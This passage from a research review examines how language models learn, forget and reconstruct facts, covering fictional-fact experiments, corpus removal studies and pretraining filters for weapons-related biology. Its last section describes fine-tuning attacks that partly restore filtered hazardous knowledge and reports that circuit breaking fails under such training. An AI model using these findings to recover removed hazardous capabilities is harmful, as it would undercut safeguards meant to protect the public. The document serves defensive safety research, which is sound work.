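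Some evidence also supports the proposed mechanism. Kim and colleagues rescaled the final checkpoint's weights to make the least active half of the rows contribute more, and the model then learned new facts better. When they made those rows even less active, it learned worse. But the boosted model still learned less well than earlier checkpoints with the same knowledge entropy, so entropy can't be the whole explanation. The correlation of 0.94 between entropy and learning across checkpoints adds little evidence, because many properties of a network change steadily during pretraining.

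Nearly all experiments with fictional facts start from a finished model, the stage at which a high learning rate does the most harm. This problem doesn't apply to natural facts that the model saw earlier in pretraining. When a fine-tuned model fails to learn or use a fictional fact, the researcher's choice of learning rate may therefore be part of the cause.

### The choice of learning rate

Models seem to learn facts stated in the training text poorly at both very low and very high learning rates. In the experiments on biomedical abstracts, the earliest checkpoint learned most at 0.0004 and the final one at 0.0001. Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on web pages from after its training cutoff, using the same data at nine learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0003. Its score on questions about recent news peaked at 0.00003 and fell sharply at higher rates.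 Its average score on general benchmarks was still rising at the highest rate, so a researcher who tuned the rate on those benchmarks would have chosen one that damaged factual recall.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement on news questions came from learning particular facts. Across the six models in the main study, the average score on questions about events after the training cutoff rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the models also improved by an average of 0.028 on questions from articles published after the last page in the new training data, so they couldn't have read about those events. They may have become better at guessing what recent news looks like, or learned background that makes some outcomes more likely. Öncel and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised pages, but the same result makes the test a poor measure of how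 well a model stores a fact.

The same study found that LoRA did almost as well as full training when its addition to the frozen weights was large enough. On questions about recent events, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.484 before the new training, 0.540 after full training and 0.534 with the larger of two LoRA additions. This suggests that experimenters can use LoRA in place of full training to study how models learn stated facts. But the failure of all-layer LoRA on the hidden cities suggests that two methods that store stated facts equally well may still differ in what they allow a model to infer.

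Evidence from ordinary pretraining is harder to interpret because the learning rate changes as the model reads more data. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model with 1 billion weights through pretraining and found that it acquired the most facts in the last interval, when the rate was lowest. This shows that a low rate doesn't prevent a model from acquiring facts. But by then the model had read most of its corpus, and one more exposure may have been enough for it to recall facts it had been learning gradually for a long time.

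None of these three studies varies the learning rate and then tests whether a model can infer a fact that no document states. The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, whose models could combine facts only at certain learning rates. A failure at a single learning rate is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning can't enable a model to infer unstated facts.

### Repeated documents and unrelated text

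More repetition helps, but with diminishing returns. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the pretraining data of models with 360 million weights and varied how often each fact appeared. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of that number. If that holds over a wide range, going from 10 appearances to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

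Repeating the same few documents can even make models generalise less well. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to invent 100 events and describe them in news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained open Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. At first, the models became better at predicting both the training documents and other documents about the same events. With more repetition, they began to memorise the training documents word for word and got worse at predicting the others. When the researchers raised the share of fiction to 50% or 100%, the models memorised the training documents with no visible period of generalisation first.

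Repetition of a small set of documents is a more likely reason that these models failed to learn the facts in a usable form than the lack of unrelated text. The two are hard to separate because when fiction makes up more of the training data, the model gets through the documents faster and repeats them sooner. Slocum and colleagues implanted usable claims with a mixture that was half fiction, but they had 40,000 different documents for each claim. The hidden-city models trained on no other text, but in a single pass.

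Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained models on structured lists of the people, places and other details of each event. A list states the facts more plainly than a blog post, but the models trained on lists improved least on questions about the events, even though they had memorised the lists almost perfectly. Leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts made little difference. The result for lists agrees with the earlier evidence that varied wording helps, but it isn't a fair test of this, because there were far fewer lists than documents. The models therefore trained on each list many more times, and the researchers did not correct for this.

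A control group casts doubt on what any of these models learned. The researchers kept a third of the events out of training and asked Llama 3.1 8B four-option questions about both groups. Its accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on the events in its training data and from 30.5% to 43.4% on the events left out, so nearly all of the improvement came from something other than learning the particular facts.

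The way the researchers made the questions explains part of this. Almost a third of the questions included "Western and Eastern" as an option, often where it made no sense, and the untrained model frequently chose it. Training on the documents taught the model to reject such options. The model may also have made better base-rate guesses because it had learned what kinds of names and places usually appear in these stories. Without the unseen events for comparison, a gain of 13 percentage points would have looked like knowledge of the fictional facts. Studies that measure only a model's improvement after training on invented documents could easily make this mistake, but the shuffled baseline in the hidden-city task guards against it.

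Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether documents like theirs would have any visible effect at 0.0005% of a corpus of about a trillion tokens, or whether each event would need many more documents. Even that share, one token in 200,000, is about 60 times the share that evidence about all five hidden cities would make up in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

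## What does a model's existing knowledge do to a new fact?

When researchers add a new fact to a pretrained model, the model's existing knowledge can slow the learning of that fact or let the model guess it correctly without having learned it. Learning the new fact can also damage the existing knowledge. Slow learning and damage can make the model seem worse at inferring facts than it is, while guessing can make it seem better.

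### Slow learning and lost answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used real facts to measure both how slowly a model learns new facts and how much damage learning them does. They collected 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2, a Google model, using ten sets of examples in the prompt. If every answer was wrong, they counted the fact as unknown. If the model's most likely answer was right under all ten prompts, they counted it as highly known. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts.

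The model fitted unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 epochs, when it did best on other questions, it had fitted most of the known facts in its training set but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The model had little to learn about the known facts beyond the format of the answers, so this difference doesn't show that existing knowledge made the unknown ones harder to learn.

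The evidence of damage is stronger. Across the runs, the percentage of correct answers to test questions about other facts roughly followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*,

where *K* and *U* are the known and unknown facts that the model had fitted, each as a share of the training set. After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, the model answered 55.8% of the test questions about highly known facts, compared with 98.4% after equally long training on highly known facts. Training on unknown facts also hurt answers about relations that did not appear in the training set, though less severely.

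*How do language models learn facts?* found the same kind of damage in small models that had learned only invented biographies. During fine-tuning on new people, the models' recall of the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the old people helped the models recover later but didn't prevent the initial drop.

*How do language models learn facts?* also offers some evidence of resistance. A model that knows only how common each answer is can reach a loss of

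*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of people with answer *a*. This is the loss of a perfect base-rate guesser. As the models learned about the people in their training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in it, which is worse than guessing from base rates. Fine-tuning then has to undo these answers before it can teach the right ones, and the researchers attribute much of the damage to the training steps this takes.

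### Damage depends on resemblance

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reinterpret these errors as forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and held out other highly known facts. Accuracy on the known training facts shows whether the model has learned the question format, accuracy on the unknown facts shows whether it has learned anything new, and accuracy on the held-out facts shows what it has forgotten.

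Held-out accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without those facts in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the drop. Training only the attention parts of the network also prevented the forgetting, but the model then learned just 1% of the unknown facts. That may suit a developer who wants to change a model's style, but it doesn't work for an experiment on fictional facts, which requires the model to learn them.

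Their other remedy, self-distillation, is more useful here. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy, and then continued training the model on all the facts, penalizing it when its predictions moved away from the copy's. Held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model to place invented locations in real countries. Some locations had name-like labels such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They also made two intermediate kinds of label by replacing one or two tokens in the name-like ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 invented locations. Similarity is the average cosine between the original model's internal activity on the invented label and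 on real cities.

| Label | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented locations, the fall was 39 points for name-like labels and at most 4 for random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a simple lack of storage space can't explain the difference.

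Kaplan and colleagues explain it by treating the network as a memory that links a vector *k* for each place to a vector *u* for each country. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of country *y* for Milan by

η ⟨*u*_y, *u*_Greece − *ū*⟩ ⟨*k*_Bergadena, *k*_Milan⟩,

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average country vector, weighted by the model's current predictions for Bergadena. The last factor measures how similar the two places look to the network. If it is large, learning about Bergadena pushes Milan towards Greece too. The researchers regard this account as qualitative. They also allow that the old fact may remain in the weights while the model loses the ability to retrieve it.

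The same formula suggests that resistance, damage and guessing have a common source, although the paper uses it only to explain forgetting. If Bergadena looks like Bergamo, the model should lean towards Italy before any training. That leads it to guess correctly if the experimenter has put Bergadena in Italy, but makes the fact harder to learn if the experimenter has put it in Greece.

Even the choice of name may therefore affect an experiment's results. "City 50337" looks more like a random identifier than a real city's name, so training on its distances probably did little harm to the geography GPT-3.5 needed to identify Paris. Invented people with realistic names are riskier. If a fine-tuned model can't identify who created Nadia's favourite programming language, the training may have damaged its knowledge of Scala's creator. Researchers can check for this by also asking the fine-tuned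 model directly who created Scala.

### New facts that leak into other answers

Learning a new fact can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each containing one of 12 keywords. One text associates joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also described polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion.

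The researchers measured this spread as the average of

*P*_after(keyword) / *P*_before(keyword)

over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as colours. Its size depended mainly on how surprising the keyword was in its text. If the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand before training, the keyword spread, and otherwise it hardly did. The pattern appeared after just three readings, spaced 20 batches apart. On prompts about other themes, such as jobs, the spread was much weaker.

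Sun and colleagues reduced the spread in two ways without preventing the model from learning the text. Adding intermediate statements that made the keyword less surprising reduced the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight updates reduced it by 96% in PaLM 2. The researchers don't know why the spread happens or why discarding those updates helps.

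Spread can look like reconstruction. If a fine-tuning set about Mary mentions French often enough, the model may answer "French" to any question about a language, including one about Mary's native language. The shuffled baseline that Treutlein and colleagues used would detect this, because the probability of "French" would rise for other writers as well. This form of the problem can't arise in the hidden-city task, because the training data never names the hidden cities.

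Invented facts are probably more prone to spread than natural ones because they tend to be more surprising. The set-up may also exaggerate the effect, since each text took up one of the eight places in 20 to 40 consecutive batches, whereas a document in normal pretraining shares its batch with thousands of others.

### Guessing facts about invented authors

A model may be able to guess a fictional fact that it can't have been trained on. *Empirical Privacy Variance* describes TOFU, a popular set of fictional facts, as 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) used a multiple-choice version of TOFU to test a method for removing knowledge from a model.

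*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* lists some of the original questions, including what kind of reviews critics have given the works of Jaime Vasquez. The reference answer is that he writes true crime and critics praise his meticulous research. Without training on the authors, the small model OLMo 1B replied that critics had given him 4.5 out of 5 stars. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, it called her an Indian actress, model and producer, although she is supposed to be a novelist. These open answers are clearly guesses. But if the Vasquez question were multiple choice, a model could pick the right answer just by finding praise for careful research more plausible than the other options.

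Guessing of this kind inflates estimates of how much a model has learned. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest correctly with probability *g*. Its accuracy is

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 80% on a four-option test. If it guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, *g* is 25% and *k* is about 73%. But if it can guess 60% of those answers correctly, *k* is only 50%. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) uses the 25% correction in a four-option test of who wrote a scientific paper, which doesn't account for the model using what it already knows to guess a plausible author.

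Measuring *g* before fine-tuning isn't enough either, because training on some invented authors can teach a model what answers about others tend to look like. This effect can be large, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues found with events they left out of training. A better baseline is the fine-tuned model's score on authors it has not seen. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) already splits TOFU into 180 authors for training and 20 for testing, which would allow this measurement.

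The same correction matters for multiple-choice questions about deleted facts. Someone who wants such a fact from the model also won't usually have four options that are certain to include the correct answer.

### Few links or many

Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but decided against it. If both the subject and the answer are invented, the experiment covers only a small part of what models normally learn, because a model has usually learned something about the subject of a new fact beforehand. If the subject is real and the answer is invented, the new fact may contradict one the model has already learned. For example, training a model on the claim that Barack Obama was born in London would test whether the new answer replaces the old one rather than whether the model can learn something new.

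A real missing fact has a known subject and no stored answer to overwrite, so it falls between these cases. Mary's native language may be missing from the corpus, but her schools, friends and publishers are not. If we treat the documents as independent, the evidence for French over Spanish is

log [P(French) / P(Spanish)] + Σ log [P(*d*ᵢ | French) / P(*d*ᵢ | Spanish)].

For an invented writer, the sum includes only the documents that the experimenter wrote, while for a real writer it also includes everything else in the corpus that bears on her. If French is the correct answer, each term is at least zero on average, so more links should help an ideal reasoner, though they can mislead it in particular cases. For example, Joseph Conrad's novels are all evidence for English, so a model would need strong evidence from his childhood to infer Polish. Associations that aren't evidence at all may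 also mislead a language model, as when it calls polluted water "vermilion" after learning a new fact that uses the word.

Some experiments suggest that links to existing knowledge help language models. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of several small models on invented biographical facts. The models learned new facts more efficiently when they already knew something about the subject than when the subject was completely new. The training data stated these facts, so the experiment did not test inference. The closest evidence on inference comes from Balesni and colleagues, whose Llama model could sometimes combine a fictional fact with a real one but could not combine two fictional facts, though their tests of the two cases also differed in other ways.

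There is weaker evidence that competing associations make facts harder to learn. Overconfidence about new people slowed learning in small models, and models dropped some implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge when those claims were criticized. But the model that learned about Bergadena eventually learned every fact it was given, although its knowledge of older facts about similar places got worse. This loss should also be smaller in pretraining, where the model keeps seeing related facts while it learns the new one, rather than only beforehand.

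On balance, the evidence suggests that real facts are easier to reconstruct than fictional ones if they fit the pattern of related facts. This evidence is indirect, because no experiment has given a model the same clues about a real subject and an invented one. For exceptions to the pattern, such as Mary's classmate from the Portuguese-speaking home, the model's related knowledge probably hinders reconstruction more than it helps.

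## What happens when a real fact is removed from the training corpus?

Removal experiments train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without text about certain facts. They give the most direct evidence on whether a model reconstructs a missing fact, because they use real facts and ordinary text. Ideally, a third model trains on the same corpus with a similar amount of text removed at random.

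Removal experiments differ in how much text they delete. A light filter removes only the sentences that name both the subject and the answer. A heavier one removes whole documents that name both, and the heaviest removes everything that names the subject. Heavier filters leave fewer statements of the fact, but they also remove clues such as Mary's letters.

### How much text has to go

In an early experiment, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) removed whole documents from C4, a large web corpus. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, they grouped trivia questions by how many C4 documents mention both the subject and the answer. They sampled 100 questions from each group, deleted every document that matched a sampled question, and trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on the remaining 70% of the corpus. This model did much worse than one trained on all of C4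 on questions that had many matching documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so accuracy on those had little room to fall.

This is good evidence that models need such documents, but it doesn't show how well they can do without them. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, and there was no control with random deletions. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for the shorter training by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training could have hurt those answers too. The filter also deleted many documents that did not state the fact, some of which may have contained clues to it. When they checked one matching document for each of 300 questions by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

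*Rewriting History* reports more targeted experiments, which retrained two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, over short stretches of early pretraining. The researchers picked facts that a model had first answered correctly at the end of a stretch, then replaced the documents in that stretch that named both the subject and the answer. Accuracy on these facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. Fully preventing the models from learning the facts required replacing every document that named either the subject or the answer, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so general damage from the replacement can't explain the result.

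The researchers mention two possible reasons why some facts survived the lighter filter. The models may have seen them stated in earlier text, or reconstructed them from chains of facts across documents. The first explanation seems simpler, because the models had already trained on unfiltered text for 1,500 to 3,000 steps. If a model learns a fact by accumulating small gains, as the results with invented passages about Mars suggest, it may have been close to the right answer before the filtered stretch began. The researchers tested neither explanation.

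Some facts, such as those tested by exam-style science questions, don't simply link two names. For these questions, the same study used a keyword search and replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question. The larger model's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 80.6% to 50.6%, against a baseline of 25.0%. In exploratory runs, replacing 2,000 documents per question made little further difference. A developer who wants to delete a laboratory step would have to rely on this kind of search, which here left the model with about half of its advantage over the baseline.

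Oji and colleagues avoided the problem of earlier text in Persian, because their English model had read no Persian before they filtered the Persian corpus. But it had read English text about many of the same facts, so it helps to separate the facts each model got right in English from those it got wrong. The table shows the percentage of Persian questions answered correctly when the wrong options were close to the right one.

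| Persian training text | Facts right in English | Facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Full corpus | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Random sentences removed | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| Sentences naming subject and object removed | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 35.6 | 19.7 |

The facts in the first column are not really missing, because the model probably learned them in English. It scores 39.9% even without any Persian sentence that names the subject. The second column is closer to a deleted fact. Removing the sentences that name both subject and object had no more effect there than removing random sentences, but removing every sentence that names the subject left the model at the level of one that had read no Persian.

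So the remaining sentences about the subject helped the model, possibly by providing clues. But the effect is small. The model trained without the sentences that name both got about 236 of the 500 facts wrong in English, so a 6-point advantage over no Persian at all is about 14 facts. As Oji and colleagues suggest, the model may also have learned from statements that run across sentence boundaries. Familiarity with the name alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the neutral sentences kept the name and the score still fell.

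The most extreme form of removal takes out the names. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on text in which placeholders replace all named people, places and events. Such a model might still be trained on Mary's letters, but it could not connect what it learned from them to her name.

### Why so many facts survive

A stricter filter on Wikipedia seems at first to have had very little effect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) wanted to test influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output, so they needed facts that a model learns from known sentences. They deleted every sentence that named both entities in a fact, and every sentence that named only one if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions in the corpus. They trained one GPT-2-style model on the full text, about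 4.8 billion tokens, and another on the filtered text.

The test covered 3,221 facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times. A model had to rank the right answer above all the other candidates, usually dozens, in three different wordings. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

That average understates the effect, because the researchers filtered only the facts that the full model had learned. The filtered model failed on 261 of these roughly 660 facts, or about 40%. It offset much of this loss by getting about 160 other facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, with the sentences about Warsaw gone, the model may choose Prague instead of Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic.

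About 400 facts still survived. Most of them are unlikely to have been reconstructed from clues about the subject, because the filter also deleted the sentences that would have contained such clues, except for the most frequently mentioned subjects. The filter probably missed some statements of the facts, because it relied on lists of alternative names, which the researchers say may be incomplete, and could miss sentences that refer to the subject only by a pronoun.

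Chance differences between training runs may also account for some of the changes. In the OLMo experiments, retraining on the same text gave different results each time, so the researchers repeated each condition several times. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model once and had no control with random deletions, so we don't know how many of the 660 facts a second model trained on the full corpus would have lost.

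Guessing is another likely reason for correct answers about removed facts. Sindlinger and colleagues used one influence method to find the ten most influential Wikipedia sentences for each fact that the filter had removed. Of these sentences, 66% named only one of the fact's two entities and 19% named both. A model that has often read "Paris" may be more likely to answer with it, whatever the question. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Christoph and colleagues that found correct answers about facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in the training text. That study attributed these answers to a preference for frequently seen words and to transfer from related facts.

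A model can also guess the answer from the subject's name. Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence about the subjects, then tested the model on facts about Persian people and culture that it got right in English. It scored 55.2% with randomly chosen wrong options and 25.0% with wrong options similar to the right one. A Persian name is enough for the model to pick an Iranian city over a foreign one, but it doesn't help the model choose between two Iranian cities.

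### Facts labelled as inferred

One removal experiment has a category for facts that a model can apparently infer. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. They designed it so they could switch off what it had learned from any single article, and they checked how well this worked by comparing the result with a model retrained without that article.

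They used GPT-5 to turn factual sentences into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. If a fact appeared in several articles, they called it shared. They divided the rest into "unique facts", which the retrained model got wrong, and "inferred facts", which it still got right. The measure was the truth ratio,

TR = *p*(*a*) / [(1/*n*) Σ *p*(*wᵢ*)],

where *a* is a paraphrase of the right answer, *w*₁, …, *wₙ* are the wrong answers, and *p* is the probability the model gives an answer, adjusted for its length. A fact counted as right if the ratio was above 1.

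Ghosal and colleagues compare the average truth ratios of the classes but do not state how many facts the inferred class, or any other class, contains. In a related test, they took 200 randomly chosen facts that each appeared in only one article and switched off that article's contribution. Most of the truth ratios fell towards zero, but some stayed high. If retraining has a similar effect, inferred facts are a minority of the facts found in a single article, but the experiment does not measure the rate of inference.

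The label also doesn't show that the model inferred anything. Ghosal and colleagues offer only an intuition that these facts can be inferred from shared knowledge or from the most similar remaining article. A truth ratio above 1 may just reflect a base-rate guess. For example, if the deleted article said that Mary's first publisher was in Paris, and the wrong answers were Lyon, Geneva, Brussels and Lille, a model that knows nothing about Mary could still prefer Paris because many French-language publishers are there.

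The threshold is also low, because it compares the right answer with the average of the wrong ones rather than with the best of them. If a model gives the right answer a score of 0.20 and the four wrong ones 0.35, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio is

0.20 / 0.125 = 1.6,

and the fact counts as right although the model prefers a wrong answer. Even a model with no relevant knowledge would often pass. If its scores for one right and four wrong answers were independent draws from the same exponential distribution, the ratio would exceed 1 with probability (4/5)⁴ ≈ 0.41. Real scores won't follow this distribution exactly, but the example shows that a sizeable class of "inferred" facts could arise by chance.

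Some of the facts may also have been stated in other articles. To check for this, the researchers used software that matches sentences with similar meanings. It could miss a fact that another article spreads over two sentences, and the retrained model could then learn the fact from that article. Asking the model where other writers' first publishers were, as in the shuffled baseline from the hidden-city experiments, would help to identify the guesses. To find leftover statements, the researchers would have to search the remaining articles more thoroughly.

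### Recognising a fact and recalling it

All the removal studies described so far, except the one by Kandpal and colleagues, test recognition by giving the model a set of possible answers and checking whether it prefers the right one. Models usually need more training to recall the answer to an open question.

In *The Future of Facts*, researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, each stated in ten different ways. After every pass through the data, they tested recall with open questions, such as what cures an invented disease, and recognition by asking whether a particular cure was correct. All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. At some points recognition was well above chance while recall was still near zero, and the training loss did not reflect this gap. When the models later learned unrelated facts, recall collapsed but recognition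 declined more slowly.

Tests of two large commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, fit the same pattern. The questions covered stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which receive very different amounts of coverage on the web. The models could neither recognise nor recall facts with little coverage, could only recognise those with more, and could do both for those with plenty. This evidence is weaker than the fine-tuning results because the researchers couldn't control the models' training data.

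Removing text about a fact reduces the model's exposure to it, and may leave the model able to recognise the fact but not recall it. The models in the OLMo, Persian and Wikipedia experiments might therefore fail to produce some of the surviving facts when asked open questions. The comparison isn't exact, since judging one proposed answer differs from ranking several by their probability, but both tasks give the model the answer to assess.

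Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, studied an unusual type of model, trained to look facts up in a database instead of storing them in its weights. They deleted facts from the database, turned off the lookup, and asked the model open-ended questions. It gave the deleted answer in about 13 of 12,228 tests (0.11%). With the full database, it had answered roughly a third to a half of the questions correctly. Correct base-rate guesses were thus very rare, although a model trained to rely on lookup may be worse at guessing than an ordinary one.

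When Raeesi and Roed deleted facts from the database but let the model keep looking things up in it, the model answered correctly 0.7% of the time with the original database and 13.6% with one that contained deliberate near-duplicates. One near-duplicate listed Washington, D.C. as the seat of the US government, while the deleted fact named it as the capital. The model didn't need to infer much in such cases, because the database still contained the answer under another description. A filtered corpus can also retain a removed fact in different wording.

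Open questions can also understate what a model has retained. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on models that learned facts one after another from repeated statements. Some earlier facts no longer appeared in any test answer, but statements of them kept about 69% of the log probability they had gained in training. When the models failed, they usually gave the most recently learned fact instead. A removal experiment should therefore test models both with options and with open questions. A high score with options and a low score on open questions would suggest that the model has some information about the fact but can't produce it without seeing the options.

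### Fictional and removed facts compared

No published study seems to test the same type of inference with both fictional facts and real facts removed from a corpus. Researchers who use fictional facts know which evidence supports the hidden fact because they wrote it. Those who remove real facts choose ones such as capitals and birthplaces, delete text that may state them, and don't record which remaining documents bear on the answer. If a model could still name Mary's native language after this filtering, we couldn't tell which kind of inference, if any, it had used.

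For two-hop reasoning, the closest comparison is between two studies that removed no facts from the training data. Llama sometimes combined a fictional fact with a real one, and OLMo 7B sometimes combined two real facts, even though the combinations were not in their training data. But the success rates are weak evidence about whether fictional facts are easier to combine, because the studies used different questions and success depends heavily on the type of bridge entity (the entity that links the two facts).

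Research on grammar compares the two methods more directly, and they give different results. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. Their models still generalised to this construction, apparently with the help of related ones. Patil and colleagues filtered other constructions out of Wikipedia text and also concluded that models can learn from indirect evidence. By contrast, Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into the training data and found that models learned how to use a word from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

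If facts behave like grammar, experiments with invented items could underestimate what models reconstruct from a real corpus. An ordinary construction is related to many others in the language, while an invented word appears only where the experimenter put it. But Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the filters in the removal studies may have missed some direct evidence, in which case those studies overestimate what models can infer. Their results lend this some support. When they filtered four other grammatical patterns out of corpora of 1.3 and 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy fell to about chance or below on three of them. They suspect that their filter missed some examples of the fourth.

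To settle the question for facts, researchers would need to choose real facts that follow from identifiable evidence elsewhere in the corpus. They would train one model with every statement of the fact removed but the evidence kept, and another with both removed. If only the first model could give the answer, it would have reconstructed the fact. Researchers could also add invented subjects to the same corpus, with equally frequent evidence of the same kind, and compare how often the models reconstruct real and invented facts. Existing studies provide parts of this design, including random deletions in the Persian experiment and repeated runs in the OLMo one, but none deliberately keeps the evidence while deleting the statements.

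The existing removal experiments also use models with at most 7 billion weights, and they test immediate answers without letting the model reason in writing first. Written reasoning made a large difference when models had to combine fictional facts, so these experiments may miss much of what a larger model could work out from a filtered corpus.

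## Which conclusions about filtering hazardous knowledge survive?

The removal experiments deleted text about individual facts such as capitals and birthplaces. A developer worried about weapons would filter out a whole topic, and several groups have trained models from scratch on corpora filtered this way. Their results are mostly encouraging for filtering but less informative about reconstruction, because removing a topic also removes many of the clues a model could use to reconstruct the missing facts.

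### Models that never learned the topic

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after filtering out biology that could be relevant to biological threats. The strong filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a list of the topic's vocabulary, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus. The weak filter differed only for the last 50 billion tokens, where a small classifier reviewed the documents that the list had flagged and restored the harmless ones.

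The researchers tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but related to hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scores each answer separately, without being shown the others. The filtered models scored at chance on that version, and their general knowledge barely declined.

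To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on research papers about the removed topic, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's shorter account of the same work, reports that the filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a chosen topic, failed after a small amount of the same training. EleutherAI calls the effect of filtering "resistance" rather than "robustness" because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited amounts of good data.

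The filtered models could still use information given to them in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right abstract.

Anthropic's experiment found a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered corpora of the same size. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction relative to chance:

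(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, and two thirds of that advantage remained after filtering. Both scores are lower than what always choosing the longest answer would get on the benchmark's biology questions, so a small change in how the model guesses could affect the scores as much as a change in knowledge. Chen and colleagues also found that adding a second classifier, the best of six on artificial test documents, made the filter slightly worse than no filter. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

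### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a document about cheese may contain one sentence about an infection. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic and tried to preserve ability in the neighbouring field of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

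They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how much each filter slowed the learning of medicine. If a filtered model uses compute *C* to reach some loss on medical text, and an unfiltered one would need only *C*₀, then

slowdown = *C* / *C*₀.

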